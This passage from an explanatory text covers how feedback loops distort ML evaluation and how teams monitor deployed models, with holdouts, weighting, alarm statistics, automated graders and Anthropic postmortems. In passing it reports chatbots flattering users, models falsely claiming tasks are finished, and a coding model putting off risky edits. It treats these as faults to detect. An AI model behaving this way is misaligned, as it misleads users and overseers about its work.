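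OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with its policies, which can make a long conversation seem safer than it is. If 99% of replies comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of at least one failure. Failures in real conversations probably cluster, so fewer conversations would have a failure, but those that do would have more of them.

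These simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the results are not forecasts of how often a fault will occur. A forecast would require simulating ordinary users in realistic proportions, and language models don't necessarily imitate them well. Some of the simulated therapy clients described earlier had the same weakness. A team could test its simulated users in the way OpenAI tests its simulated tools, by having them continue old conversations and asking a judge to pick out the real continuation. This would show whether the simulated users behave like the old model's users, but the team would still have to assume how people will react to the new model.

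### Simulating several rounds of retraining

The longest forecasts also include retraining. Biswas, She and Kang (2023) proposed a general scheme for this in *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops*. A model makes predictions about a simulated population, a decision-maker acts on them, and a transition function determines how people change in response. Another function determines which of those changes the model can observe. Some of the observations become training data, the model is retrained, and the cycle repeats. The team runs the simulation from different starting points and under different rules, and tracks a quantity it cares about, such as the share of people in one district who are refused treatment.

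One example is NarxCare, software that gives American patients a risk score for opioid overdose, from 000 to 999. Doctors and pharmacists see the score, which depends partly on how many prescribers and pharmacies a patient has used. Some people break down opioids much faster than others and need a larger dose. If a cautious doctor prescribes too little, a patient in pain may go to a second doctor, which raises the score, and the next doctor prescribes even less. A test of the score on past records would miss this because it would treat the visit to the second doctor as a fact about the patient.

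Biswas and colleagues offer a plan but no experimental results. They acknowledge that a simulation will be wrong if the transition function omits something important, but argue that even a rough model can be informative, as it often is in economics. The recommender simulations described earlier follow the same pattern, as does He and colleagues' later simulation with medical notes.

The coffee-machine shop could do this in a spreadsheet. It trains its assistant every three months on chats that ended without a complaint. Suppose that 2% of the answers contain a pleasing mistake, such as the two-year warranty, and that customers complain after 10% of correct answers but only 1% of these mistaken ones. A mistaken answer then has a 99% chance of entering the training data and a correct one a 90% chance, a ratio r of 1.1. If the next version reproduces its training data exactly, each update multiplies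 the odds of a mistaken answer by r:

| r | Now | After one update | After four updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (customers complain more about the mistake) | 2% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 1.1 | 2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

A replay of past chats with the current version would give 2% in all three cases. The table shows that the result depends almost entirely on r, so the shop should measure r before the update. Staff can check a sample of past chats for mistakes, then count how many chats with mistakes and how many without ended in a complaint. Estimating r after the first update would work less well, because the shop would expect 22 mistakes in 1,000 checked chats if r is 1.1 and 30 if it is 1.5, and chance alone moves such counts by about five.

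## Keeping a comparison that the model has not influenced

A team can measure a feedback loop's effect only by comparing the live data with something outside the loop. In the earlier one-number forecast, retraining settled at 20, which left the team with one equation, 20 = μ + 20ε, and two unknowns. Suppose the team now uses a forecast of 10 for a small random group of cases, and the average outcome in this group is 15. That gives a second equation, 15 = μ + 10ε. Subtracting it from the first leaves 5 = 10ε, so ε is 0.5 and μ, the average without the model, is 10.

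Teams usually get such a comparison in one of four ways:

| Comparison | What it can measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised slice: chance decides a small share of cases | Mistakes in cases that the model normally hides | Some cases get a worse decision |
| User holdout: some users do not get the update | Changes in people's behaviour over months | Those users miss improvements, and the team has to run two versions |
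| Frozen version: an old checkpoint stays available | Slow change over many updates | The old version goes out of date |
| Independent human labels | Accuracy, judged without the model's help | Paid time, and no knowledge of outcomes that never happened |

### A randomised slice

Suppose a spam filter blocks 10,000 messages in a week. Nobody reads them, so mistakes go unreported. The team delivers a random sample of 100 anyway, and 4 turn out to be legitimate. The sample is one hundredth of the blocked messages, so the filter has probably blocked about 400 legitimate ones.

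That estimate is rough because it depends on only four messages. At the 95% level, a count of 4 is compatible with an expected count of about 1.1 to 10.2, so the number of wrongful blocks could be roughly 110 to 1,020. If the team delivered 1,000 messages and found 40 legitimate ones, the range would narrow to roughly 290 to 545, but users would receive 960 pieces of spam instead of 96. Even the wide range is useful, since it rules out the possibility that the filter makes only a dozen such mistakes a week. The four messages are also training examples that the filter would otherwise never have had. A bank could get the same kind of data by lending to a few of the market traders its model rejects.

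Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends a slice of this kind for filters. The team sets aside 1% of all traffic and shows users everything in it. A filter that blocks 75% of unwanted messages will then still block at least 74%. The guide warns that this is less practical for filters that block 95% or more. One likely reason is that the slice causes a larger relative increase in spam when the filter is better. With the 75% filter, the share of spam that gets through rises from 25% to 25.75%, which few users would notice. With a 99% filter, it nearly doubles, from 1% to about 2%. For measurement alone, Google suggests a slice of 0.1% or even 0.001%, because ten thousand examples are enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

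Staff also have to leave the slice unchanged. If an engineer quietly removes the messages that look most dangerous, the rest are no longer a random sample of what the filter blocks. A written rule that excludes, say, messages with infected attachments is better, though the estimate then doesn't cover those messages.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

A filter scores most of the messages it blocks as nearly certain spam, so a uniform random sample of blocked messages would deliver mostly obvious spam. The team can deliver a larger share of the doubtful messages if it records each message's chance of being delivered and weights each delivered message by one divided by that chance.

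| Blocked messages | Number | Chance of delivery | Delivered | Legitimate | Weight | Estimated wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 15 | 20 | 300 |
| Nearly certain | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The weighted total is 400 legitimate messages, or 4% of all blocked messages. Without weights, the team would count 16 legitimate messages among 180, or 9%, and overestimate the filter's error rate by more than a factor of two. The same weights apply when the next version trains on these messages. The correction for police patrols described earlier is similar, but it discards records instead of weighting them.

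The estimate now depends heavily on one message. If the team had missed the single legitimate message in the second row, the total would have been 300, and if it had found two, 500. Weighting also cannot account for messages that had no chance of delivery, so it cannot correct the logs of a model that always makes the same decision in the same situation.

### Random reserves at Bing

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, applied this method to the ads in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They began with an example of how ordinary logs can be misleading. On 4,000 result pages, users clicked the second ad 7.5% of the time when the model predicted many clicks on the first ad, and 6.2% of the time when it predicted few. A strong first ad therefore seemed to help the second. But when the researchers looked separately at second ads that the model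 rated highly and those it rated poorly, a strong first ad went with fewer clicks in both groups. The first ad probably seemed to help because people who are shopping click more on every ad. Another unrecorded factor could reverse the conclusion again.

The researchers randomised the reserve, the minimum score that an ad needs to appear above the search results. For each page, Bing multiplied the usual reserve by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected data on 22 million pages in five weeks. To estimate the effect of a higher reserve, they gave more weight to pages with a high multiplier. The weight was the probability of the page's multiplier under the proposed setting, divided by its probability in the experiment. They could use the same data to estimate the effects of many other changes, such as making the reserve depend on the search.

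Bottou and colleagues checked the method by actually lowering the reserves by about 18% on a second set of pages. The number of ads, the number of clicks and the revenue all closely matched the estimates. They also measured the effect of randomising by comparing the randomised pages with pages that had normal reserves. The randomised pages had slightly more ads above the results, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly.

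Estimates for reserves far outside the tested range were much less certain because a few pages got enormous weights. The researchers left those pages out and calculated how large an error this could cause. If that error is large, the team needs to randomise over a wider range, whereas a large sampling error only requires more data.

The method has a more serious limit for studying feedback because Bing randomised pages, not people. Each user saw a mixture of reserves and could not get used to any of them, so the estimates show what would have happened if neither users nor advertisers had reacted to the change. The method corrects for the model's choice of what to show, but it cannot be used to detect whether people grow tired of ads, which requires keeping the same people in the same condition for a long time.

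### User holdouts

Facebook has shown almost no ads to one group of users since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company assigns people to this group at random when they open an account, so ads on Facebook have never shaped their habits there. In 2022 the group made up 0.5% of 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people.

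Users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who did not. The researchers also offered 53,166 people money to give up Facebook for a month. The median amount people asked for was $31.04 among those who saw ads and $31.95 among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, but the results are still a useful warning. A team that measured only time would have concluded that ads made Facebook considerably less valuable to its users.

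*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Typical experiments last between three days and three months. The experts thought that a short-term gain rarely turns into a long-term loss. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

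The exceptions include changes to the quality of content, which are the kind that recommenders learn from. Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer of its quality rules, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the holdout.

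The Netflix figure is therefore only partly reassuring. Two months may include few rounds of the feedback loop, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence on longer periods is scarce. Teams tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run for a long time are unrepresentative.

A holdout also becomes harder to interpret as it gets older. If everyone else receives ten updates in a year, the holdout measures only their combined effect. It isn't completely isolated either, because its members read posts by people who use the new version. And if the old version keeps retraining on everyone's clicks, it will gradually learn from the new one.

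### Frozen versions and human labels

A frozen version can reveal changes that are too gradual to notice from one release to the next. In the earlier example of five small steps towards flattery, a comparison with the first version would show the full rise of 45 percentage points. This takes fairly little effort for a language model, since the team can store the old checkpoint and run both versions on the same few thousand prompts. A company that rents its model, like the coffee-machine shop, may lose access when the supplier withdraws the old version, so it should save that version's answers while it can.

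The old version's training data doesn't cover new products or new slang, so some of the gap between the versions will be due to ordinary ageing. To separate this from the effect of the loop, the team can retrain the old version only on data from a randomised slice or from people who did not use the model. Both versions are then up to date, and most of the remaining difference comes from the data that the loop has affected. The comparison is fair only if both are trained on the same amount of data, so the team usually has to train a copy of the live version on less data than normal.

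Human labels provide a standard that does not depend on any version of the model. Google's guide advises engineers not to rely on their own impressions, because they are too close to the product and their time is expensive. It recommends paying laypeople to judge examples or testing on real users. When staff dislike something that no metric captures, such as too many joke apps in an app store's search results, the guide suggests having people label those apps so that the team can count them.

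Labellers must not see the model's answer before they give their own. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and labellers who see its answers accept half of the wrong ones. The measured error is then 5%, and a next version trained on these labels will learn the accepted mistakes as correct answers. Even labellers who don't see the model's answers can share its bias, and they can't know whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

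### A/B tests with shared training data

The two versions in an A/B test often keep learning during the test, and *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes training both on the same pool of records as standard practice. Each version's results then depend partly on data that the other produced, which biases the comparison even when assignment is random. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this error symbiosis bias.

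This can make the worse version win. Suppose a film service must choose between two new films, one that 50% of viewers like and one that 60% like. A cautious algorithm always shows the film with the better record so far. On its own, it gets stuck on the worse film half of the time, so on average 55% of its viewers like the film they see. A second algorithm usually does the same but picks a film at random for 10% of viewers. It soon identifies the better film and shows it to 95% of viewers and the worse film to 5%, so 59.5% like the film they see.

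| | Cautious algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Each runs alone | 55% | 59.5% |
| Both share data in an A/B test | 60% | 59.5% |

In the test, the cautious algorithm learns which film is better from the other algorithm's experiments, so it never has to show the worse one. The company therefore releases the cautious algorithm to everyone. When the next new films arrive, no algorithm is experimenting any more, and satisfaction falls to 55%.

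Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved that, in general, sharing data during a comparison can make an algorithm that experiments too little look better than it is. In their model, when such an algorithm runs alone, the number of satisfied users it loses by showing the wrong items grows in proportion to its audience, but with shared data that number stays below a fixed limit. Sharing data does not change which algorithm wins if the worse one is worse because it experiments too much.

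They also propose a check that needs no separate data. The company moves users to the apparent winner in stages and watches the average across all users. If the average falls as that version gets more traffic, that version is probably the wrong choice. In the film example, the average would fall once too few people were left with the exploring algorithm to try out new films.

Brennan and colleagues analysed a test on a large deployed recommender in which users in a quarter of countries got more recently published content. The algorithm was supposed to stay the same in the other countries, but people there also watched more new content if their tastes overlapped strongly with those of the treated countries. This is what one would expect if data from the treated countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere, but it is a correlation based on a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers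 do not regard it as rigorous proof.

### Separating each version's data

The obvious remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, which Brennan and colleagues call a data-diverted experiment. This prevents each version's data from improving the other, but leaves each with less training data. If the new version gets 5% of users, the old version has nineteen times as much data. A better design compares two equally small groups, one for each version, and keeps everyone else on the old version but outside the analysis. Both versions then have little data, though the shortage may still affect one more than the other. Every test also requires two sets of training data and two training processes.

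Brennan and colleagues simulated other designs. One assigns whole clusters of similar users to the same version, which gives less precise results. Another divides the items as well as the users, so each version has fewer items to recommend. All the designs reduced the bias compared with an ordinary test, but none was best for every pair of algorithms.

Oh and colleagues tried a compromise for a company that bids for advertising space. Their new model learned from the old model's records only where the two would have made similar decisions. To measure the new model's performance without the old one's influence, they first let it handle all the traffic for two days and kept a frozen copy. They then gave the copy and four other versions 20% of the traffic each for three days.

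| Training data | Cost per click (local currency) |
|---|---|
| Frozen copy, trained without the old model | 19.58 |
| Shared records | 9.73 |
| Separate records | 10.74 |
| Shared records, except where the old model bid more | 20.02 |

A cost of 9.73 is a poor estimate of how the new model performs alone, though it would look like a great success in an ordinary test. The version with separate records was nearly as far off, perhaps because it had too little data. These results are only suggestive, because they come from one advertiser, the frozen copy's 95% range runs from 13 to 32, and the copy could not adapt to changes in the market. In a simulation with much more data, separate records removed nearly 90% of the distortion, and a filter based on which ad the models chose did slightly better.

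Shared data can also make a good update look useless. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that a new thumbnail format on Roblox, a gaming platform, had no significant effect in tests but a positive one after launch. Creators had redesigned their thumbnails for the new format, which they had little reason to do while few users saw it. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other changes after launch could have contributed to the improvement. They recommend a stage in which each version gets half of the traffic, since the effect may grow as more people use the new version.

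Separating the data does not stop users from influencing one another. Someone with the old version may see posts that friends found through the new one, or play a game with people who have the new version. Assigning whole countries or groups of friends to one version reduces this problem, but the company then has far fewer units to compare.

### How Google measured ad blindness

Some loops are too slow for an ordinary test because people take time to change their habits. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the rest follows the same curve, a two-week test captures only 28% of the effect.

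Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied such an effect at Google. They asked whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which they call ads blindness. The opposite is ads sightedness. Both are hard to measure because showing more ads also changes the number of clicks immediately. This immediate effect varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine, and even small variations can hide the slower change in users.

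Google's first solution was to keep observing users after the test ended. One group of users saw the new selection of ads for several months while another saw the old one. Then both groups saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in their behaviour had to come from what they had seen before. The drawback was that Google had to wait until the test was over to learn the result.

The second solution gave results every day. Google kept one group of users on the new ads throughout, and each day it also showed them to a different, randomly chosen group for that day only. Suppose that on day 60, the permanent group clicks on 4.7% of the ads and the one-day group clicks on 5%. Both groups see the same selection of ads, so the difference of 0.3 percentage points shows that the permanent group has learned to click less.

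In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click moved smoothly toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, including how useful the advertiser's page was. This let them predict the long-term effect of many changes from short-term measurements of quality.

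In response to these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. In a short test, showing more ads would probably have looked better.

A weakness of the method is that Google identified users by cookies, small files that browsers store and people can delete. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists unstable cookies and survivorship bias among the problems of such tests. People whose cookies last for months may be unusual, and those who dislike the new version may leave. Hohnhold and colleagues answer that faulty cookies would not explain why the effect depended so consistently on ad quality. That is a good argument for their results, but a team that copies the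 method should still check how many people have left each group.

A chatbot company could use the same design to compare people who have had a new version for three months with people who get it for one day. This might show that long use makes people check answers less often, which the A/B test of GPT-4o was too short to show. But both groups would be using the same model, so the comparison would not show the effect of what the model had learned from their ratings. To measure that effect, the company would also need a version trained without those ratings.

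### When chance should not decide

An unwanted email wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, but withholding medical care can kill a patient. A judge who detains someone before trial has to give reasons specific to that person, so a lottery can't justify detention. Releasing people at random is also dangerous, because a defendant may threaten a witness.

In medicine, the ethics are less clear when chance decides only who gets a risk score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes that a hospital calculate no score for a small group of patients, whose doctors rely on their own judgement. The hospital then trains the next version of the model on data from this group. The paper concedes that this looks ethically doubtful but argues that many hospitals have no good alternative, because without such a group, later updates would give everyone worse scores. Patients who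 received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, because their doctors knew the score when they decided not to treat them.

Withholding scores from a comparison group does more harm when the model is more helpful. In the earlier hospital example, extra care cut a patient's risk from 60% to 20%. To measure the 60% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital would need about 370 such patients without scores. About 150 of them would come to harm that the score would have prevented, which would be indefensible. If the score reduced the risk by only one percentage point, the expected number would be about four. But a strong effect also misleads the next version of the model most, so the need for a comparison group is greatest when it is hardest to justify. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) weighs the benefits and harms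 of such groups, along with patients' autonomy and fairness, and discusses how the groups differ from randomised trials.

A random audit avoids some of the problem because it gives people extra attention instead of taking it away. Suppose a model rates 5,000 patients as low-risk, and a nurse examines 100 of them at random. If three need treatment, the model has probably missed about 150. The only care lost is whatever the nurse would otherwise have provided in that time. But the audit doesn't measure how many high-risk patients would have recovered without treatment.

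Staggered introduction suits a hospital that cannot train all its staff at once. With 12 wards, it could draw lots for the order and start three wards every three months. The wards still waiting show what happens without the model in the same season. Staff who move between wards will make the difference harder to measure, and the comparison ends when the last three wards start. The hospital can repeat the procedure for each major update, but this compares the new version with the old one, not with care without a model.

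For bail, a court can sometimes use variation that already exists. If the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more defendants than others, the lenient judges' records show how people whom stricter judges would have detained behave after release. If the judges all start to follow the same risk score, this variation shrinks, and nobody learns what would have happened if the people they all detain had been released.

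## Monitoring after release

A randomised slice or a frozen version is useful only if someone keeps checking the results after a release. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a deployed model so that the team notices when its behaviour or effects change. Most teams already monitor their software for crashes and slow responses, but a feedback loop rarely causes either. A chatbot that flatters its users responds as quickly as one that doesn't, and a risk score that steers doctors away from treatable patients doesn't crash the software.

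### What to watch

The most useful measurement depends on how the model's outputs return to it.

| Loop | What to watch | What can look healthy anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides which cases produce data | Results in the randomised slice, and groups with no recent outcomes | Accuracy on the cases it selected |
| Predictions change the outcome | The outcomes themselves, such as deaths or defaults, for each recommendation | AUC and calibration |
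| Users' ratings train the next version | How often the model agrees with false statements or avoids work | Approval and daily use |
| The model's text trains later versions | Variety of answers, and word frequencies | Fluency |
| Other systems use the outputs | Jumps in other teams' figures on the days of updates | The figures that the model's own team collects |

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 engineers who run models for uses such as chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. Successful teams judged a model by a measure the whole business cared about, such as the share of people who subscribe, as well as by its accuracy. This keeps engineers from counting gains that nobody needs as successes. But clicks and subscriptions are often part of the feedback loop, so the team also needs to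 track an outcome that the model is not trained to increase. For the shop that sells coffee machines, this could be whether a customer's machine works a week after the chat.

An overall figure can hold steady while one group's results get worse, so teams should also measure each group separately. But a single alarm limit works badly for groups of different sizes. Suppose 10% of answers are normally wrong, and an alarm sounds when a group's error rate moves by 5 percentage points. In a group with 50 checked answers, chance alone would set it off nearly one time in four. In a group with 100,000, a real rise of 3 points would not set it off, even though that means 3,000 more wrong answers.

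*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes both mistakes in fairness audits and proposes calculating the smallest difference detectable in each group's data. In this example, that difference is roughly 12 points for 50 answers, 2.7 for 1,000 and 0.3 for 100,000. If a group is too small for a difference that matters to be detected, the dashboard should mark its result as unknown, not as normal.

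A simple measure of variety is the chance that two customers who ask the same question get the same recommendation. If the coffee shop's assistant recommends four machines equally often, the chance is 25%. If one machine's share rises to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, the chance rises to 52% (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). Each recommendation may still be sensible, so staff who read one chat at a time would find nothing wrong.

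Word counts revealed how often OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, but only after a researcher thought to check that word. Software can instead compare how often each word appears in the current model's answers and in the first version's. Testing 50,000 words at a 5% significance level would flag about 2,500 by chance alone, so it is better to rank the words by the size of the change, leave out very rare ones, and read example sentences for the top fifty.

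The team should also count how often the model refuses a request, asks a question instead of acting, or passes the case to a person, because most other measures cover only the work the model attempted. Cursor tracked the share of Composer's responses that contained edits, and this is how it discovered that the model was putting off risky edits.

Staff and users notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but the people who report them are not typical. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views from workshops held by NIST, the American standards agency. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Customers also don't complain about mistakes that pleased them, so the shop still needs its random samples of chats.

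### A baseline that moves with the fault

Many alarms compare each version of a model with the one before it, which catches sudden faults but can miss gradual ones. For example, if a fault becomes 2% more common with each update and the alarm sounds only at a rise of 5%, the alarm will never sound, however common the fault becomes.

| Update | Fault rate (original version = 100) | Rise since previous version | Rise since original version |
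|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 104.0 | 2% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 106.1 | 2% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 121.9 | 2% | 21.9% |
| 20 | 148.6 | 2% | 48.6% |

An alarm that compares each version with the previous one never goes off, even though the fault is 49% more common after 20 updates. If the original version is used as a fixed baseline instead, the alarm goes off at the third update. If the fault became 4.9% more common with each update, it would be 2.6 times as common after 20 updates, and the first alarm still would not go off.

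An alarm that compares today with the past 30 days can miss a gradual fault, because the 30-day average rises along with the fault. Changing the test questions can also hide a gradual decline. Many of the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study regularly add recent failures to their tests, and at one company three people review the failed predictions every week. This keeps the tests relevant, but if a model scores 90% in January and 90% in June on different questions, nobody can tell whether it has improved. Keeping some of the questions unchanged allows a direct comparison.

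It makes sense to run both comparisons, since comparing with the previous version helps show which release introduced a sudden fault. But the team should not reset the fixed baseline each time its alarm sounds. In the example above, resetting it would produce six alarms in 20 updates, each for a rise of about 6%. Each would look like a new, minor problem, and nobody would see that the fault had become nearly 50% more common.

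### How much data an alarm needs

The table assumes that the team knows the exact fault rate, but in practice it has to estimate the rate from a sample. For rare faults, the number of replies needed in each of two periods is about

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the fault rates in the two periods. The factor 7.84 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change. To tell 10 faults per 100,000 replies from 15, the team needs

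7.84 × 0.00025/0.00005² = 784,000

replies in each period, all of them checked for the fault. Smaller changes take far more:

| Change in faults per 100,000 replies | Replies needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 235,000 |
| 10 to 15 | 784,000 |
| 10 to 11 | 16 million |
| 10 to 10.2 | 400 million |

A rise from 10 to 10.2 is a single 2% step. Few teams could measure so small a change, so lowering the alarm limit to 2% would not make comparison with the previous version effective. After 20 such steps the rate is 14.9, and distinguishing that from the original 10 takes only about 825,000 replies in each period. Even with a fixed baseline, reliably detecting the 6% rise at the third update would take about 43 million replies, so the alarm may well sound later in a smaller service.

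The coffee shop's staff check 200 chats a quarter. If 2% of chats contain a mistake, they can expect to find four, and they could reliably notice only a rise to about 8%. To notice a rise to 3%, they would have to read about 3,800 chats a quarter, which would take more than 300 hours. If nearly all the mistakes concern warranties, which come up in a tenth of chats, the same rise would take the error rate in those chats from 20% to 30%, and staff could notice it by reading about 290 of them a quarter. They would learn nothing about mistakes on other subjects if they read only warranty chats, so they should still read some chats at random.

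### False alarms

Suppose a team has 50 monitors, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day. Together they raise one false alarm every two days on average. If a real problem occurs once a month, about 15 of every 16 alarms are false. If the team then runs every monitor separately for ten groups of users, it can expect five false alarms a day.

People soon stop responding to alerts when few of them are urgent. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that "90% of them aren't immediate", and others described colleagues silencing their alerts, which can hide a real drop in performance. Better alert thresholds are hard to set. One engineer said that nobody knew what values to choose, and when the person who chose them leaves the company, their successor may not understand the reasons. At one company, new engineers follow an experienced colleague until they learn which alerts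 matter. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found that false and badly prioritised alerts were still a common complaint.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only when a monitor crosses its limit two days in a row. If the days are independent, the 50 monitors then raise 50 × 0.01² = 0.005 false alarms a day, or one every 200 days. A real fault that has an 80% chance of pushing a monitor over its limit each day has a 64% chance of doing so on both of the first two days. The delay is acceptable for a loop that takes months to build up, but not for a sudden fault on the day of a release.

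One company in Shankar and colleagues' study was working on a different remedy, a model that shows or hides each alert based on how often engineers acted on earlier alerts of the same type. This would create a feedback loop inside the monitoring system. If tired engineers ignore one type of alert, the model hides later alerts of that type, and nobody learns whether they were real. Showing a small random share of them anyway would prevent this, for the same reason that a spam filter should deliver a few of the messages it would otherwise block.

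### Automated graders

Nobody can read 784,000 replies, so companies run automated graders, like those in OpenAI's forecasts, on a random sample of live conversations. These graders can check for problems that a word count would miss, such as flattery or false claims that a task is finished.

Even a small error rate makes a grader much worse at detecting a change in the rate of rare faults. Suppose a grader catches 90% of faults but also flags 0.1% of the replies that have none. If the true fault rate rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000 replies, the flag rate rises only from 109 to 113.5 per 100,000. Detecting that change takes about 8.6 million replies in each period, eleven times as many as with a perfect grader. If staff read every flagged reply and discard the false flags, about 870,000 replies are enough, but they have to read nearly 1,000 flagged replies in each period.

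Staff also need to read some of the replies that the grader did not flag, or they can't know what it misses. Suppose the grader flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. Staff read 200 of the flagged conversations and find a real fault in 120, which suggests about 600 faults among all 1,000. They also read 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged conversations and find two faults, which suggests another 198. By these estimates, the grader caught about 600 of 798 faults, or 75%. But with only two faults found in the unflagged sample, the number missed could be anywhere from about 24 to 715, so the grader's true catch rate could be as low as 46% or as high as 96%.

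Naveed and colleagues recommend checking such graders against expert review or later outcomes, on both flagged and unflagged cases. They also recommend repeating the check for different models, subjects and periods, since a grader that works well on one version's answers may miss faults in the next version's answers. They consider the evidence that such graders are reliable in live use still weak.

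A feedback loop is especially hard to detect when the grader and the model share faults. This is likely if the company builds both from the same base model or trains both on the same ratings. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a mistake, and the grader misses half of these because it makes the same mistakes, so the reported rate is 1%. The company removes the flagged answers from the training data, and in time the mistakes that the grader can recognise disappear. The reported rate falls to zero, but 1% of answers still contain a mistake.

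Adding a grader model from another company can help with faults particular to one family of models. It helps less with errors that both families learned from the same web pages. The safest checks, such as running the code, looking up a warranty in the manual or waiting for the outcome, do not depend on any language model's judgement. The grader should stay the same from one version of the deployed model to the next. If the team has to replace it, they can run the old and new graders on the same stored conversations and measure the difference in scores.

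### Faults that passed Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when Claude, or products built on it, got worse. Both show how faults can pass a company's internal tests and be discovered through complaints. The causes were software bugs and product decisions, not feedback loops from training on Claude's own outputs or users' reactions.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three infrastructure bugs. On 5 August, the system began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer conversations. A routine change to traffic distribution made this worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Two more bugs followed in late August.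 One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the software drop the most probable next word.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. One of the models had in fact been worse for 56.5 hours, though Willison remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

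Comparing servers directly can reveal a fault that is hard to see in the overall average. Suppose that 5% of answers are normally bad, but 50% are bad when requests go to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.36%, and a team would have to check about 59,000 answers in each period to notice. With a few dozen answers from each type of server, the difference would be obvious. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

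Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three product changes:

| Change | Live in 2026 | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning once when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug cleared it at every turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
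| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell |

The second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to keep answers short caused no decline in the chosen evaluations during several weeks of testing, but Anthropic ran a broader set during the investigation and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The reduction in reasoning was a different kind of mistake, because the tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence and the company misjudged whether users would accept it.

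Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Meanwhile some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic credits the users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. It also plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public, which would make their impressions a better guide to what users experience.

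A feedback loop could be harder to find this way. Each of these faults began on a particular date, so engineers could look for a change made around that time, whereas a loop may grow a little with every update. People also complain only if they dislike the result. Users of Claude Code notice when their agent forgets what it was doing, but many users of a flattering chatbot are satisfied with it.

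### What privacy rules out

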